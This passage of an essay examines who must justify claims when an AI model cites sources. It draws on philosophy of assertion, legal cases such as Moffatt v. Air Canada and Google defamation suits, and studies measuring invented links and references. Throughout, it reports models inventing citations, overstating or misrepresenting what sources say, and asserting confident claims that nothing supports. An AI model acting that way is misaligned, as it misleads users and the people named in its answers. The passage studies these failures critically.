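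This excuse isn't very convincing for a flat sentence about beams. The mismatch move needs a believable story, and "I wrote that there were two cracked beams, but I didn't mean to say so" isn't one. It is more believable if the answer begins, "Here is what the documents say", or if the page calls it a summary. *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* warns that where such denials are easy, hearers carry more of the responsibility for their beliefs than they realize. The speaker may still be to blame for a misunderstanding that was easy to predict, but this is a moral fault and doesn't oblige the speaker to produce grounds for the claim. (The law can be stricter, since a person who repeats a defamatory claim may be liable even after naming its source.)

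### Two sources, one claim

A summary often contains claims that appear in none of its sources. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives a harmless example: "Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km [1][2]." The first source describes Ganymede as the largest moon in the solar system, and the second gives its diameter. Neither source contains the whole claim, but anyone who accepts both has to accept it.

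Other combinations depend on what the reader knows or assumes. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, consider the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The evidence gives 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the theatrical editions of three films. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim is about the theatrical editions. If someone objects that the extended editions are longer, the writer has to answer, rather than the people who published the three running times, because the writer added up the times and left out the word "theatrical".

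Now suppose the bridge answer had said, "Repairing the cracked beam will cost 14 million dollars [2][3]." The inspectors recorded a cracked beam, and the council minutes give 14 million dollars as the total for repairs to the bridge, which might include other work, such as a new road surface. Neither the inspectors nor the council said that repairing the beam would cost that much, so only the writer can defend that claim. The citations hide this because they would look the same if both documents contained the whole claim.

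### A paraphrase stronger than its source

Suppose the inspectors wrote that road salt *probably* caused the crack, and the answer reads, "Road salt caused the crack [2]." The inspectors are experts, and they did blame the salt. Van Elswyk's account explains why the writer still can't defer to them. A hearer may defer to a speaker only for a claim no stronger than the one the speaker signalled. In his example, someone says it is possible that a corgi splooted (lay flat with its back legs stretched out behind). A hearer who then tells a third person that the corgi *did* sploot has to defend that claim alone.

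By dropping "probably", the writer has also changed what the third person may ask. "How do you know that?" suits a flat statement, but it is an odd question for someone who said "probably". The inspectors can explain why salt is the most likely cause, which is all they committed to do, so they never had to answer the question that the writer has now invited.

A weaker paraphrase is safer, but it can still mislead. If the inspectors wrote that they found a crack and judged it harmless, "Inspectors found a crack [2]" follows from what they wrote, but a reader may take it as a reason to stay off the bridge. The inspectors would agree that the sentence is true, but would probably complain that it leaves out their judgment.

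### When only one of the disagreeing sources appears

Suppose the newspaper article says that the bridge closed in March 2021, but the council minutes say April. The model has both documents and writes, "The bridge closed in March 2021 [1]," citing the article. This reports the article accurately but leaves out evidence that the date may be wrong. The journalist might be willing to defend the March date, but the model, like Ana with her aspirin, shouldn't cite the article without mentioning the minutes.

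A widely used kind of test would not catch this. Rashkin and colleagues count a sentence s as attributable to a passage P if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s". They first spell out what the sentence means in context where necessary, so that "he was 25 years old" becomes a sentence about George Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* came out. They deliberately leave the truth of the sentence and the quality of the source to other tests. This division of work is sensible, but it means they check "p [1]" by asking whether "According to [1], p" is true. The March sentence passes this test, as would a sentence copied accurately from a hoax.

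The obvious fix is to write that the newspaper gives March and the council gives April. This gives the reader more information without committing the writer to either date, and it leaves the newspaper and the council to justify their own dates.

### Labels for quotation, paraphrase and inference

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose that interfaces show how a sentence relates to its source, not just that it has one. They gave four commercial systems a made-up company's quarterly report and asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated "$847.2 million", another quoted the figure along with the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth gave a paraphrase that took the user's "revenue" to mean the report's "total revenue" without saying so. An ordinary check would count all four answers as supported.

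The gap is wider if the user asks whether Acme is doing well, because the answer depends on what counts as doing well. The interface they imagine would use labels to distinguish direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, deduction that relies on an assumption, and induction. If a document contains the sentence "The cat sat on the mat," then "An animal sat on the mat" would be labeled as a deduction that relies on the assumption that a cat is an animal.

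Worledge and colleagues had already defined some of these categories more exactly. If Q stands for the cited quotations and u for the sentence in the answer, a paraphrase requires Q ⇔ u, meaning that each follows from the other. An "entailed" sentence requires only Q ⇒ u, so it may leave things out but may not add claims. An "abstractive" sentence may add uncited claims. In their evaluation of seven systems, people found the more abstractive answers up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to check the citations. Restricting every answer to quotations would therefore lose much of this usefulness, which is a reason to prefer labels.

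With these labels, a reader would know to check the words and context of a quotation, and to check whether a paraphrase had dropped a "probably". For an inference, the reader can ask the writer for the missing premise, since the source's author may never have accepted it. *Road salt caused the crack* and the claim about the 14 million dollar beam would both need a label showing that the writer had gone beyond what the inspectors said.

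This taxonomy is so far a proposal, without a tested interface. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge several problems with it. Almost any inference relies on some unstated assumption, so the categories could multiply until nobody can apply them consistently. It isn't obvious what counts as one statement, or how to label a claim when its evidence is spread over several documents that disagree. They also note that a model's explanations of its own reasoning are unreliable. If a model wrote the labels, someone would have to defend each label as well.

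Some evidence suggests that readers benefit from seeing more than a number. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers expand a citation step by step, down to the evidence in the sources that the cited source relies on. In a lab study, participants who used it revised AI-generated claims substantially better than those using a tool for chatting with papers, with about the same effort. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the interface also separates supporting evidence from contradicting evidence, which would help with the March and April dates.

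Even perfect labels would resolve only half of the ambiguity, because they describe how a sentence relates to a document. They would not show whether the writer vouches for a word-for-word quotation or merely found it.

### What a bare number leaves open

When "The bridge closed in March 2021 [1]" cites a news article, a reader can take the sentence to offer the article as evidence, to defer to the journalist, to report what the journalist wrote, or, more loosely, just to show where to read more about the closure. The marker is compatible with all four readings, but the wording counts against the last two because the sentence is about a bridge and contains no hedge.

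How a citation is read determines who must answer an objection, and how. If the writer cites the newspaper as evidence, the writer must explain why it is worth trusting. If the writer defers to the journalist, the journalist must defend the date, and the writer must show that the journalist gave it. If the writer is just reporting what the journalist said, only the journalist has claimed to the reader that the bridge closed in March, and a reader who repeats the date without attribution takes on a duty to justify it that the writer never accepted. A developer may test the citations as reports while users rely on the sentences as assertions, without either noticing the difference.

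It seems fairest to hold the writer to the assertion. Readers can't see the writer's intentions, and a writer who only wants to report can say so by adding "according to the newspaper".

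## Who defers when a model cites: the model, its operator or its user

Holding the writer responsible for the assertion helps only if the assertion has a writer. Tom reads in the model's answer about the bridge that inspectors found cracks in two beams, sees a link to their report, and wonders whether the claim is true. He can ask the model that produced the sentence, or its operator, the company or body that offers the model to users. If he has already repeated the sentence at the council meeting, other people will ask him.

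The idea that the link settles his question rests on a short argument:

1. An asserter may answer a challenge by deferring to the source of the claim.
2. A model that cites a source asserts the claim and defers to that source.
3. So when a model cites a source, the duty to justify the claim passes to the source.

Premise 1 is Brandom's and holds only if the deferral meets the five conditions, so the conclusion needs the same qualification. Premise 2 is open to a more basic doubt, because a speaker who defers passes on a duty that she took on by asserting. If the model never took on that duty, even a flawless citation to a real report by competent inspectors wouldn't be a deferral by the model.

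### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reject premise 2. They hold that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements.

First, it must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning that they serve to describe how things are. The reading on a fuel gauge has this function. The output of a language model fresh from its initial training does not, because that training rewards the model only for predicting how a text continues. Given "The bridge closed in", the model adds a likely month. Developers usually train the model further, and Butlin and Viebahn think its outputs may acquire a descriptive function if this fine-tuning aims at correctness or "groundedness" (roughly, support from outside sources). A model tuned to answer from documents is therefore a good candidate for meeting the first requirement.

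Second, the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Assertion is a social practice with norms, and on this view the norms apply only to those who can be penalized for breaking them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for being open to sanction: other people keep track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the asserter. Ana meets all three. If she gets the pharmacy's hours wrong, Tom will trust her less about shops, she knows that he will, and she would rather he didn't.

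Models may meet the first two. Users learn which systems get things wrong, and human raters' judgments during fine-tuning shape a model's later answers. Butlin and Viebahn argue that this isn't enough. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at twenty degrees. They argue that it lacks any interest in being believed, and suggest that a system with interests would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes their verdict on two early chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, that nothing is bad for these systems, including a bad rating. Sparrow could already search the web and show a passage in support of its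 answer, so the verdict covers models that cite.

The third condition may seem too strict, because a tourist on his last evening in town makes an assertion when he directs a stranger to a pharmacy, yet loses nothing if he is wrong. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that people could sanction the tourist, even if nobody will get the chance. That seems right, but whether a system meets the condition then depends entirely on whether it has interests, which is hard to establish and could change as developers build different systems.

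It also matters less to Tom than it might seem, because he wants grounds, and a model without interests can still fetch the inspectors' findings for him. The model has no stake in getting the number of beams right, but the operator does, since it can lose customers and a court can order it to pay.

### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the ethics of conversation. He argues that cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for each other, meaning that each is disposed to give the other's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say. If Tom asks Ana about the pharmacy because he needs his prescription tonight, she takes that into account. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge as successful human assertions do, which in turn requires the ability to cooperate.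 Almotahari concludes that present-day models can't assert because they are incapable of discursive respect.

Almotahari supports the premise about models with a test. Respect within a joint undertaking calls for respect in return, because a partner who takes the benefit and gives nothing back is mooching. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk off while she is halfway through answering you, but you owe a model nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still writing. He concludes that the model had nothing like respect for you, since otherwise you would owe it some in return.

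Almotahari himself suggests that people owe models no respect because models can't suffer the harm that disrespect does, such as feeling small. But then closing the tab may be harmless only because a model can't be hurt, so the test may not show whether the model was disposed to give your question its proper weight. He would answer that a disposition that calls for nothing in return isn't the one that matters in human conversation. That answer is consistent, but it depends a lot on how much he includes in "respect".

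He also argues more directly that training a model to produce plausible text leaves it indifferent to the truth. This argument is weaker for a model fine-tuned to stay close to its sources, though some critics doubt that fine-tuning changes much. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call language models "incidental truth tellers" and argue that training on human feedback improves rhetoric more than truth.

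Even if Almotahari is right, the duty to justify may extend to claims that he wouldn't count as assertions. He reserves the word "assertion" for one way of transmitting knowledge, and grants that small children assert things only in a looser, everyday sense. Yet a parent can ask a four-year-old how she knows that the dog ate the cake, and expect some sort of answer.

### The case for the model

Almotahari lists nine works whose authors think that chatbots or other machines do make assertions. In one of them, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why a gate change announced over an airport loudspeaker would be an assertion when an employee announces it but not when a computer plays the same words. Both announcements have the same function, and passengers learn about the gate in the same way.

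Freiman and Miller call such outputs "quasi-testimony". Williams and Bayne object that the category also includes the date stamp on a photograph, so it doesn't capture what is distinctive about a chatbot. A loudspeaker announcing a gate also can't address a listener's doubts, so a passenger who thinks the gate is wrong has to ask at the desk.

Williams and Bayne offer better reasons to think that chatbots assert. One purpose of their outputs is arguably to inform. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and telling stories. People who complain that a model "hallucinates" assume that some of its outputs, unlike its short stories, present things as facts. Most importantly for the duty to justify, chatbots behave much as asserters should when someone challenges them. They defend and explain their statements, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and retract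 claims that turn out to be unsupported. If Tom types "How do you know?", the model can quote the inspection report.

Williams and Bayne consider four objections to this: that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't track what other people think, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. They argue that chatbots lack each of these things only in part. A blind person, for example, can partly grasp "red" from its role in reasoning. In an experiment they describe, researchers found directions in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true, and shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true. The evidence that models could track other minds was patchier when Williams and Bayne wrote. They conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhat like a toddler who answers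 "zoo!" when asked what she did today.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that a speech act can be partial, since someone either bets or doesn't. The graded picture fits children better, though it doesn't rescue premise 2. If the toddler says that the zoo is shut tomorrow and adds, "Daddy said," a doubter will ask her father. Mentioning him is useful, but nobody would say she had passed on a duty to justify, because nobody thought she had much of one. A proto-asserter's citation may help a doubter in the same way.

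In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever sort accounts of assertion by whether they define it through norms, effects, causes or commitments. They suggest revising the theory by abstracting from the human details until some notion of assertion fits machine-learning systems. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to show that the new notion is better than the old ones. Tom faces a further problem, because assertion in this new sense might no longer bring a duty to answer him.

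Brandom's inferentialist theory seems to accommodate machines more easily than most. It explains what sentences mean by the inferences that speakers may draw from them, and it defines assertion by what people hold each other to. Users do hold models to what they say. In one of Löhr's examples, a user complains that a film did not start at eight, and the assistant apologizes. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies Brandom's standard to a short answer that Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gave about banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends. On that standard, people who give reasons are bound by how they repair or withdraw what they have said.

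Models have trouble retracting a claim for good. Suppose a model tells Tom, a resident, that two beams in his building are cracked, and links to a source. Tom pastes in the line from the source that mentions only one, and the model corrects its answer. Unless the operator has built in lasting memory, the next resident who asks may be told two again, with the same link. If a pharmacist admitted a mistake to one customer and repeated it to the next, people would conclude that she hadn't really taken it back. Only the operator can make the model's correction last, by changing its instructions, search or training.

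### A sentence with nobody behind it

If the model isn't an asserter, it has no duty to justify what it outputs, so there is no duty for the citation to discharge. An operator might welcome this result, but Tom shouldn't, because he now has a confidently worded sentence about a bridge that nobody has undertaken to defend.

Tom takes on the duty to justify the sentence as soon as he repeats it as fact. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum essay, applies this duty to people who post machine-written text, arguing that they don't know enough to post it if it contains surprising claims they haven't thoroughly investigated. Tom can't refer a challenge to the model. Like Ana with her barometer, he has only evidence, and has to defend its reliability himself.

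If the user never opened the inspectors' report, he cannot defer to them, because he got the claim from the model's answer and so fails the condition of inheritance. If he opens the report, he can defer to them for whatever he finds there, in this case one cracked beam. The citation is then useful to him, although the model has deferred to nobody.

### The model as an instrument

On the instrument view, a citation only helps users find sources. The model is a finding aid, like a library catalogue, and the user relies on the source directly. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues class language models as cognitive artifacts, along with navigation systems and online encyclopedias. They treat beliefs that people form from a model's output as instrumental beliefs, like those people form by reading a thermometer.

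Conversation with such an instrument can feel like talking to someone because, according to Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), users pretend that the chatbot is a character who can assert things, much as children pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine. They can still learn facts from it, as scientists do from their instruments. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators, when they seem much closer in substance to human speakers. They may be right, but a user who only wants to find the inspection report doesn't need to settle the question.

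The view is appealing for citations because it doesn't require the model to have interests or respect, and it makes the conditions of deferral a matter between Tom and the inspectors. On this view, a link to the wrong document is a malfunction, like a catalogue entry with the wrong shelf number.

Unlike a catalogue, which normally only points readers to sources, a retrieval-augmented model produces both a claim and a pointer, and the reader sees the claim first. Heersmink and colleagues note that chatbots differ from search engines because users get an answer in conversation instead of a ranked list of pages. In March 2023 one of these researchers asked Google and ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted. Google's highlighted search result gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802. A user who stops at the model's answer relies on the model itself, and the only defence of that answer is the model's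 record on similar questions. The link adds nothing to that defence unless its presence makes a correct answer more likely.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that present-day systems lack mental states and so can't literally testify, but argues that, to answer particular questions, philosophers can treat them *as if* they were human testifiers. Without settling what models are, we can then ask whether a model's citation would have been a successful deferral if a person had written it. If it would have failed even then, for instance because the source doesn't exist, we can tell that something is wrong without a theory of machine assertion.

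### The operator as speaker

On the proxy view, there is an asserter. A proxy assertion is one that someone makes through the words of another person or a machine. Philip Nickel's example, which Williams and Bayne retell, is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour and is responsible for what she says there. Nickel thinks that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". Butlin and Viebahn also accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions.

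The three views give different accounts of "Inspectors found cracks in two beams [2]", where the report records only one.

| | The model asserts | The model is an instrument | The operator asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes Tom grounds | The model | Nobody, until someone repeats the claim | The operator |
| What the link is for | The model's deferral to the inspectors | Showing Tom where to look | The operator's deferral to the inspectors |
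| What went wrong | The model made a claim it can't support | The instrument gave a bad reading | The operator made a claim it can't support |

Williams and Bayne raise two problems for the proxy view. The first is that a chatbot usually has no obvious principal, meaning the person it speaks for. Someone decided that a station loudspeaker should warn passengers to mind the gap, but nobody at the model's operator decided that it should mention two beams. Green and Michel name the engineers as the principal, which seems odd because an engineer who built the search tool may know nothing about bridges. Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines works better, because the department takes responsibility for every fine.

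Butlin and Viebahn raise the second problem. A proxy who reads out a script only relays it, whereas a chatbot composes its own sentences, so it seems to do too much for that role. A proxy with more freedom, such as a spokesman taking questions, makes assertions about what the principal thinks. He therefore has to be an asserter himself, and a chatbot may lack the capacities for that.

Both problems are less serious if the question is who has to answer for a sentence. A shop can stand by a price that a shop assistant quoted even if the owner never thought about that price, because the owner gave the assistant the job of quoting prices and customers can see this. By that standard, the proxy view is strongest for a chatbot on a company's website answering questions about the company's policies. It is weaker for a general search tool answering a question about a bridge, because users may not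 suppose that the operator has any view on the matter.

Löhr thinks that the proxy view fails for most of what advanced chatbots produce. He imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if Alexa wrongly reports that the sun is shining, he argues, holding Amazon responsible would be out of place, because the product it sold has to learn and the company can't control each sentence. He also distinguishes a company's responsibility to the public from what a speaker owes the person addressed. On his account, nobody owes the hearer an answer for the false statement. People must either widen their notion of responsibility to include the chatbot or have no words for what chatbots do, and Löhr prefers to widen it.

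His examples depend on a product that changes while its owner is using it and whose manual warns of this. A search summary is different because the operator chooses the model, the index and the instructions, and shows the result to strangers. The operator also chose to publish sentences without reading them, so not controlling each one is a weak excuse.

### The airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where he would have read that the airline did not give the discount after travel. He flew and then applied, and the airline refused.

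In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the company was responsible. (Given the date, the chatbot may not have been a language model at all, but nothing in his reasoning depends on that.)

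The ruling closely fits the proxy view. It also answers Löhr's point that companies owe only impersonal responsibility, because negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care to the person who relied on the statement, and the airline owed that duty to Moffatt.

Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. Rivers replied that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. The link couldn't defer the duty to justify the answer, because the page contradicted it. Even if the page had agreed, the link could hardly have moved that duty away from Air Canada, which also wrote the page. The case therefore doesn't settle what happens when an operator links to somebody else's work.

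### Repeating an accusation

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary Google often shows above its search results. The company alleges that the summary falsely described it as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, and that none of the pages linked from the summary reported such a lawsuit.

In defamation cases, the person complaining is the one the sentence is about, not the user who asked the question. The law gives that person a powerful reply to anyone who tries to defer to a source. Under the repetition rule, someone who repeats a defamatory claim is liable as if they had made it first. If Ana writes to the parish newsletter that, according to Tom, the baker waters down his milk, the baker can sue her as well as Tom. Proving that Tom said it won't protect her, because she has to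 address the claim about the milk.

The rule is stricter than ordinary listeners, who assigned less blame in Mahr and Csibra's experiment when a speaker said "Somebody told me". The law is stricter because the baker loses customers whether or not readers know where the rumour came from, and naming a respectable source may even increase the damage.

The fair report privilege is an important exception. It protects people who report on official proceedings, such as trials and public meetings, even when the accusations made there are false. It exists so that the public can follow what courts and governments do. The details vary between countries and American states, but the report generally has to be accurate, or at least a fair summary. Some American courts also require the writer to make clear that the report draws on an official source. A journalist may therefore report that a prosecutor has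 accused the baker of fraud without having to prove the fraud.

For a citing model, the privilege is close to a legal version of "I was only reporting". If Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River, an accurate summary of the complaint, with a link to it, might well have qualified. The link would have helped to show that the sentence was a report. If there was no such suit, there was no proceeding to report. An operator therefore loses the protection when a citation doesn't support the claim, which is when it would need the protection most. The repetition rule doesn't help the operator either because, according to Wolf River, no source had made the accusation for Google to repeat.

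In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, which greatly weakens the repetition rule online. A link or a copied passage fits that description fairly well, but a sentence that a model composed is much harder to fit, especially if nothing like it appears in any of the sources. If courts make that distinction, an operator will be safer when its software copies the source's words than when its model paraphrases them.

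### Rulings against Google

In 2026 a German court held Google legally liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects such liability to make answer engines stop naming businesses about which they have ambiguous information. Some firms would lose publicity, but a careful person who wasn't sure which company a lawsuit concerned would also avoid naming one.

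In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered Google's autocomplete, a simpler system than a language model, which had added words such as "fraud" to a businessman's name. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content, but held the company liable only if it failed to act once it knew of the problem. Wachter and colleagues find few general duties to tell the truth in European law, and regard this case as the most promising basis for imposing one on the providers of language models. A duty that begins when the provider learns of a problem resembles the one Ana has once she learns of the pharmacist's mistake.

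Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, Google lost its bid to escape a defamation suit in the United States by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not find Google liable. Starbuck alleges, among other things, that an earlier Google chatbot, Bard, cited invented sources for false claims about him. If so, Google, as the operator, could not have deferred to those sources to justify the claims, because they did not exist.

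### Warnings on the label

Operators can reply that they tell users not to rely on the answers. Wachter and colleagues collected such notices. Google told users to double-check Gemini's responses and offered a button that searches for related web pages, but warned that a page that appeared to match a response might contradict it. Microsoft warned that Bing would sometimes misrepresent the information it found. With these notices, operators are in effect asking users to take the instrument view.

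An American court has given such warnings some weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT, summarizing a lawsuit for a journalist, had invented an accusation that the host had embezzled money. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the warnings and the circumstances meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist, who had access to the real complaint, checked the summary and soon established that it was wrong.

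Not every user is in his position. Moffatt also had a link, but no particular reason to open it. And operators do more than issue warnings. In the same notices, Microsoft described Bing as "like having a research assistant" and promised that users could get an actual answer. An operator that says its product answers questions, and then objects that nobody should have believed the answers, uses the same defence as the writer who was "only reporting". That defence is more convincing when users can see that they are using a search aid than when they are reading a company's own help page.

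Where it fails, premise 2 is true if we replace the model with the operator. The operator asserts that inspectors found cracks in two beams, and tries to defer to them by providing the link. Tom still has his own duty. If he repeats the claim, the council can ask him for grounds, just as judges ask lawyers who file a model's citations, and his best answer is still to open the report.

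## Whether the cited source exists

Opening the report is Tom's best answer only if the report exists. Suppose the model had credited the figure of 9,000 vehicles a day to a county traffic survey and linked to the county's website. Tom clicks on the link and gets an error page. He can't tell from the page whether the county took the survey down or the survey never existed.

### Dead, stale and invented links

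Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, try to tell stale links from invented ones. They count a link as dead ("non-resolving") if the server returns an error or the connection fails. They then look up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, they count the link as stale, meaning that the page existed but has since gone. If it has no copy, they count the link as invented.

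A stale link only makes a source harder to reach. Somebody at the county did count the vehicles, and Tom can read the archived copy or phone the highways office. Neither will help if the link and the survey are both invented, because the survey doesn't exist.

A model that searches receives real addresses, but it may still write one from memory unless software copies them into the answer. Rao and colleagues suggest that systems that combine many pages may also blend their addresses. For example, if a county keeps its 2018 and 2020 traffic surveys at addresses that end in the year, a model could easily write an address ending in 2019, even if there was no survey that year.

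### How many links lead nowhere

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. DRBench has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English and includes answers from 23 systems, ten of which they analysed. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. The researchers put these questions to three models with web search and collected 168,021 links.

On DRBench, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were invented by this test. Six of the ten systems show the range:

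| System | Links | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Two of the ten are deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. They invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the eight simpler search-augmented models. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent did better than the average simpler system, perhaps because it could only cite pages it had visited, though Rao and colleagues could not check this. All ten systems are at least a generation old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products.

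Four of the OpenAI models had no stale links. They produced roughly 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues think these models may not have taken their addresses from search results. That may be right, but a model citing from memory should also sometimes recall a real page that has since disappeared. The absence of stale links could instead come from the archive lookup, for example if the models had added something to the end of each address so that it matched nothing in the archive.

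The share of dead links also varied by field. On ExpertQA, it was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. These figures are for dead links, not invented ones. Rao and colleagues also took the ExpertQA links from the search tools' records, which for OpenAI can include pages that the model consulted but never cited. The differences between fields may therefore reflect how quickly web pages disappear more than what models invent.

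### Is the estimate a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as conservative lower bounds. The test can miss inventions because an invented address may open a site's home page, and the link then counts as live.

Other errors push the rate up. Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved counts as invented once it goes offline. Their main test also treats a failed connection as a dead link, but when they retried 65 such links from ExpertQA in a real browser, about half led to working sites. They also left out links whose servers blocked automated requests. Nearly all of those turned out to be live, so this can't have hidden many invented links.

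"Estimate" seems a better word than "lower bound" because there are errors in both directions. The errors may also affect some systems more than others. Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per task, and if it linked to more obscure pages than the other systems did, the archive would have lacked more of them.

The sample is also smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives 53,090 links for the ten DRBench systems, but the counts for the individual systems add up to 23,269. An appendix repeats the larger number in a sentence about "all models", so that number may include links from the 13 systems left out of the analysis, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The percentages are calculated from the smaller number, so the discrepancy doesn't affect them.

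### References from memory and from search

Many citations have no link, only an author, a title and a year. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took one reference out of each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Any real paper counted as real, even if it wasn't the original. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. For the five models released in 2026 the figure was 35.3%. (Fifty of the missing references had themselves been inventions in published papers, so some of these passages may have been hard to find an honest source for.)

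Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in about half of its responses. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give. A speaker who can't name a source is right to decline. She still has to justify her claim, but she hasn't made anyone look for a source that doesn't exist.

Search appears to help a great deal. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for references on four cardiology topics. They found no invented references in lists of up to ten, but when they requested between 11 and 22 studies, 17% were untraceable. A model that has run out of search results but still has to add references is in much the same position as one with no search tool. The two studies set different tasks, though.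 A reference for one particular sentence is harder to find than ten papers on a well-studied treatment, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

Even with search on, models seem to fill in details from memory. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for much-cited ones. If the models had copied what they found, that gap should have been smaller.

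A citation can have a wrong page number and still point to a real source. Di Febo and colleagues count a faulty reference as real if a reader can still find the article it was meant for. The same rule suits deferral, since Tom can still find the pharmacist at the counter if Ana gets the pharmacist's surname wrong.

### Invented references in print

People who write with models now pass these inventions on. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which Topaz also led and *The Lancet* published. The audit found an invented reference in one paper in 2,828 from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. It did not establish the cause, which could also be deliberate fraud or paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts).

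Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in four collections of papers. They compared the share of titles they couldn't match to any publication with the share before ChatGPT, and from the increase they estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025.

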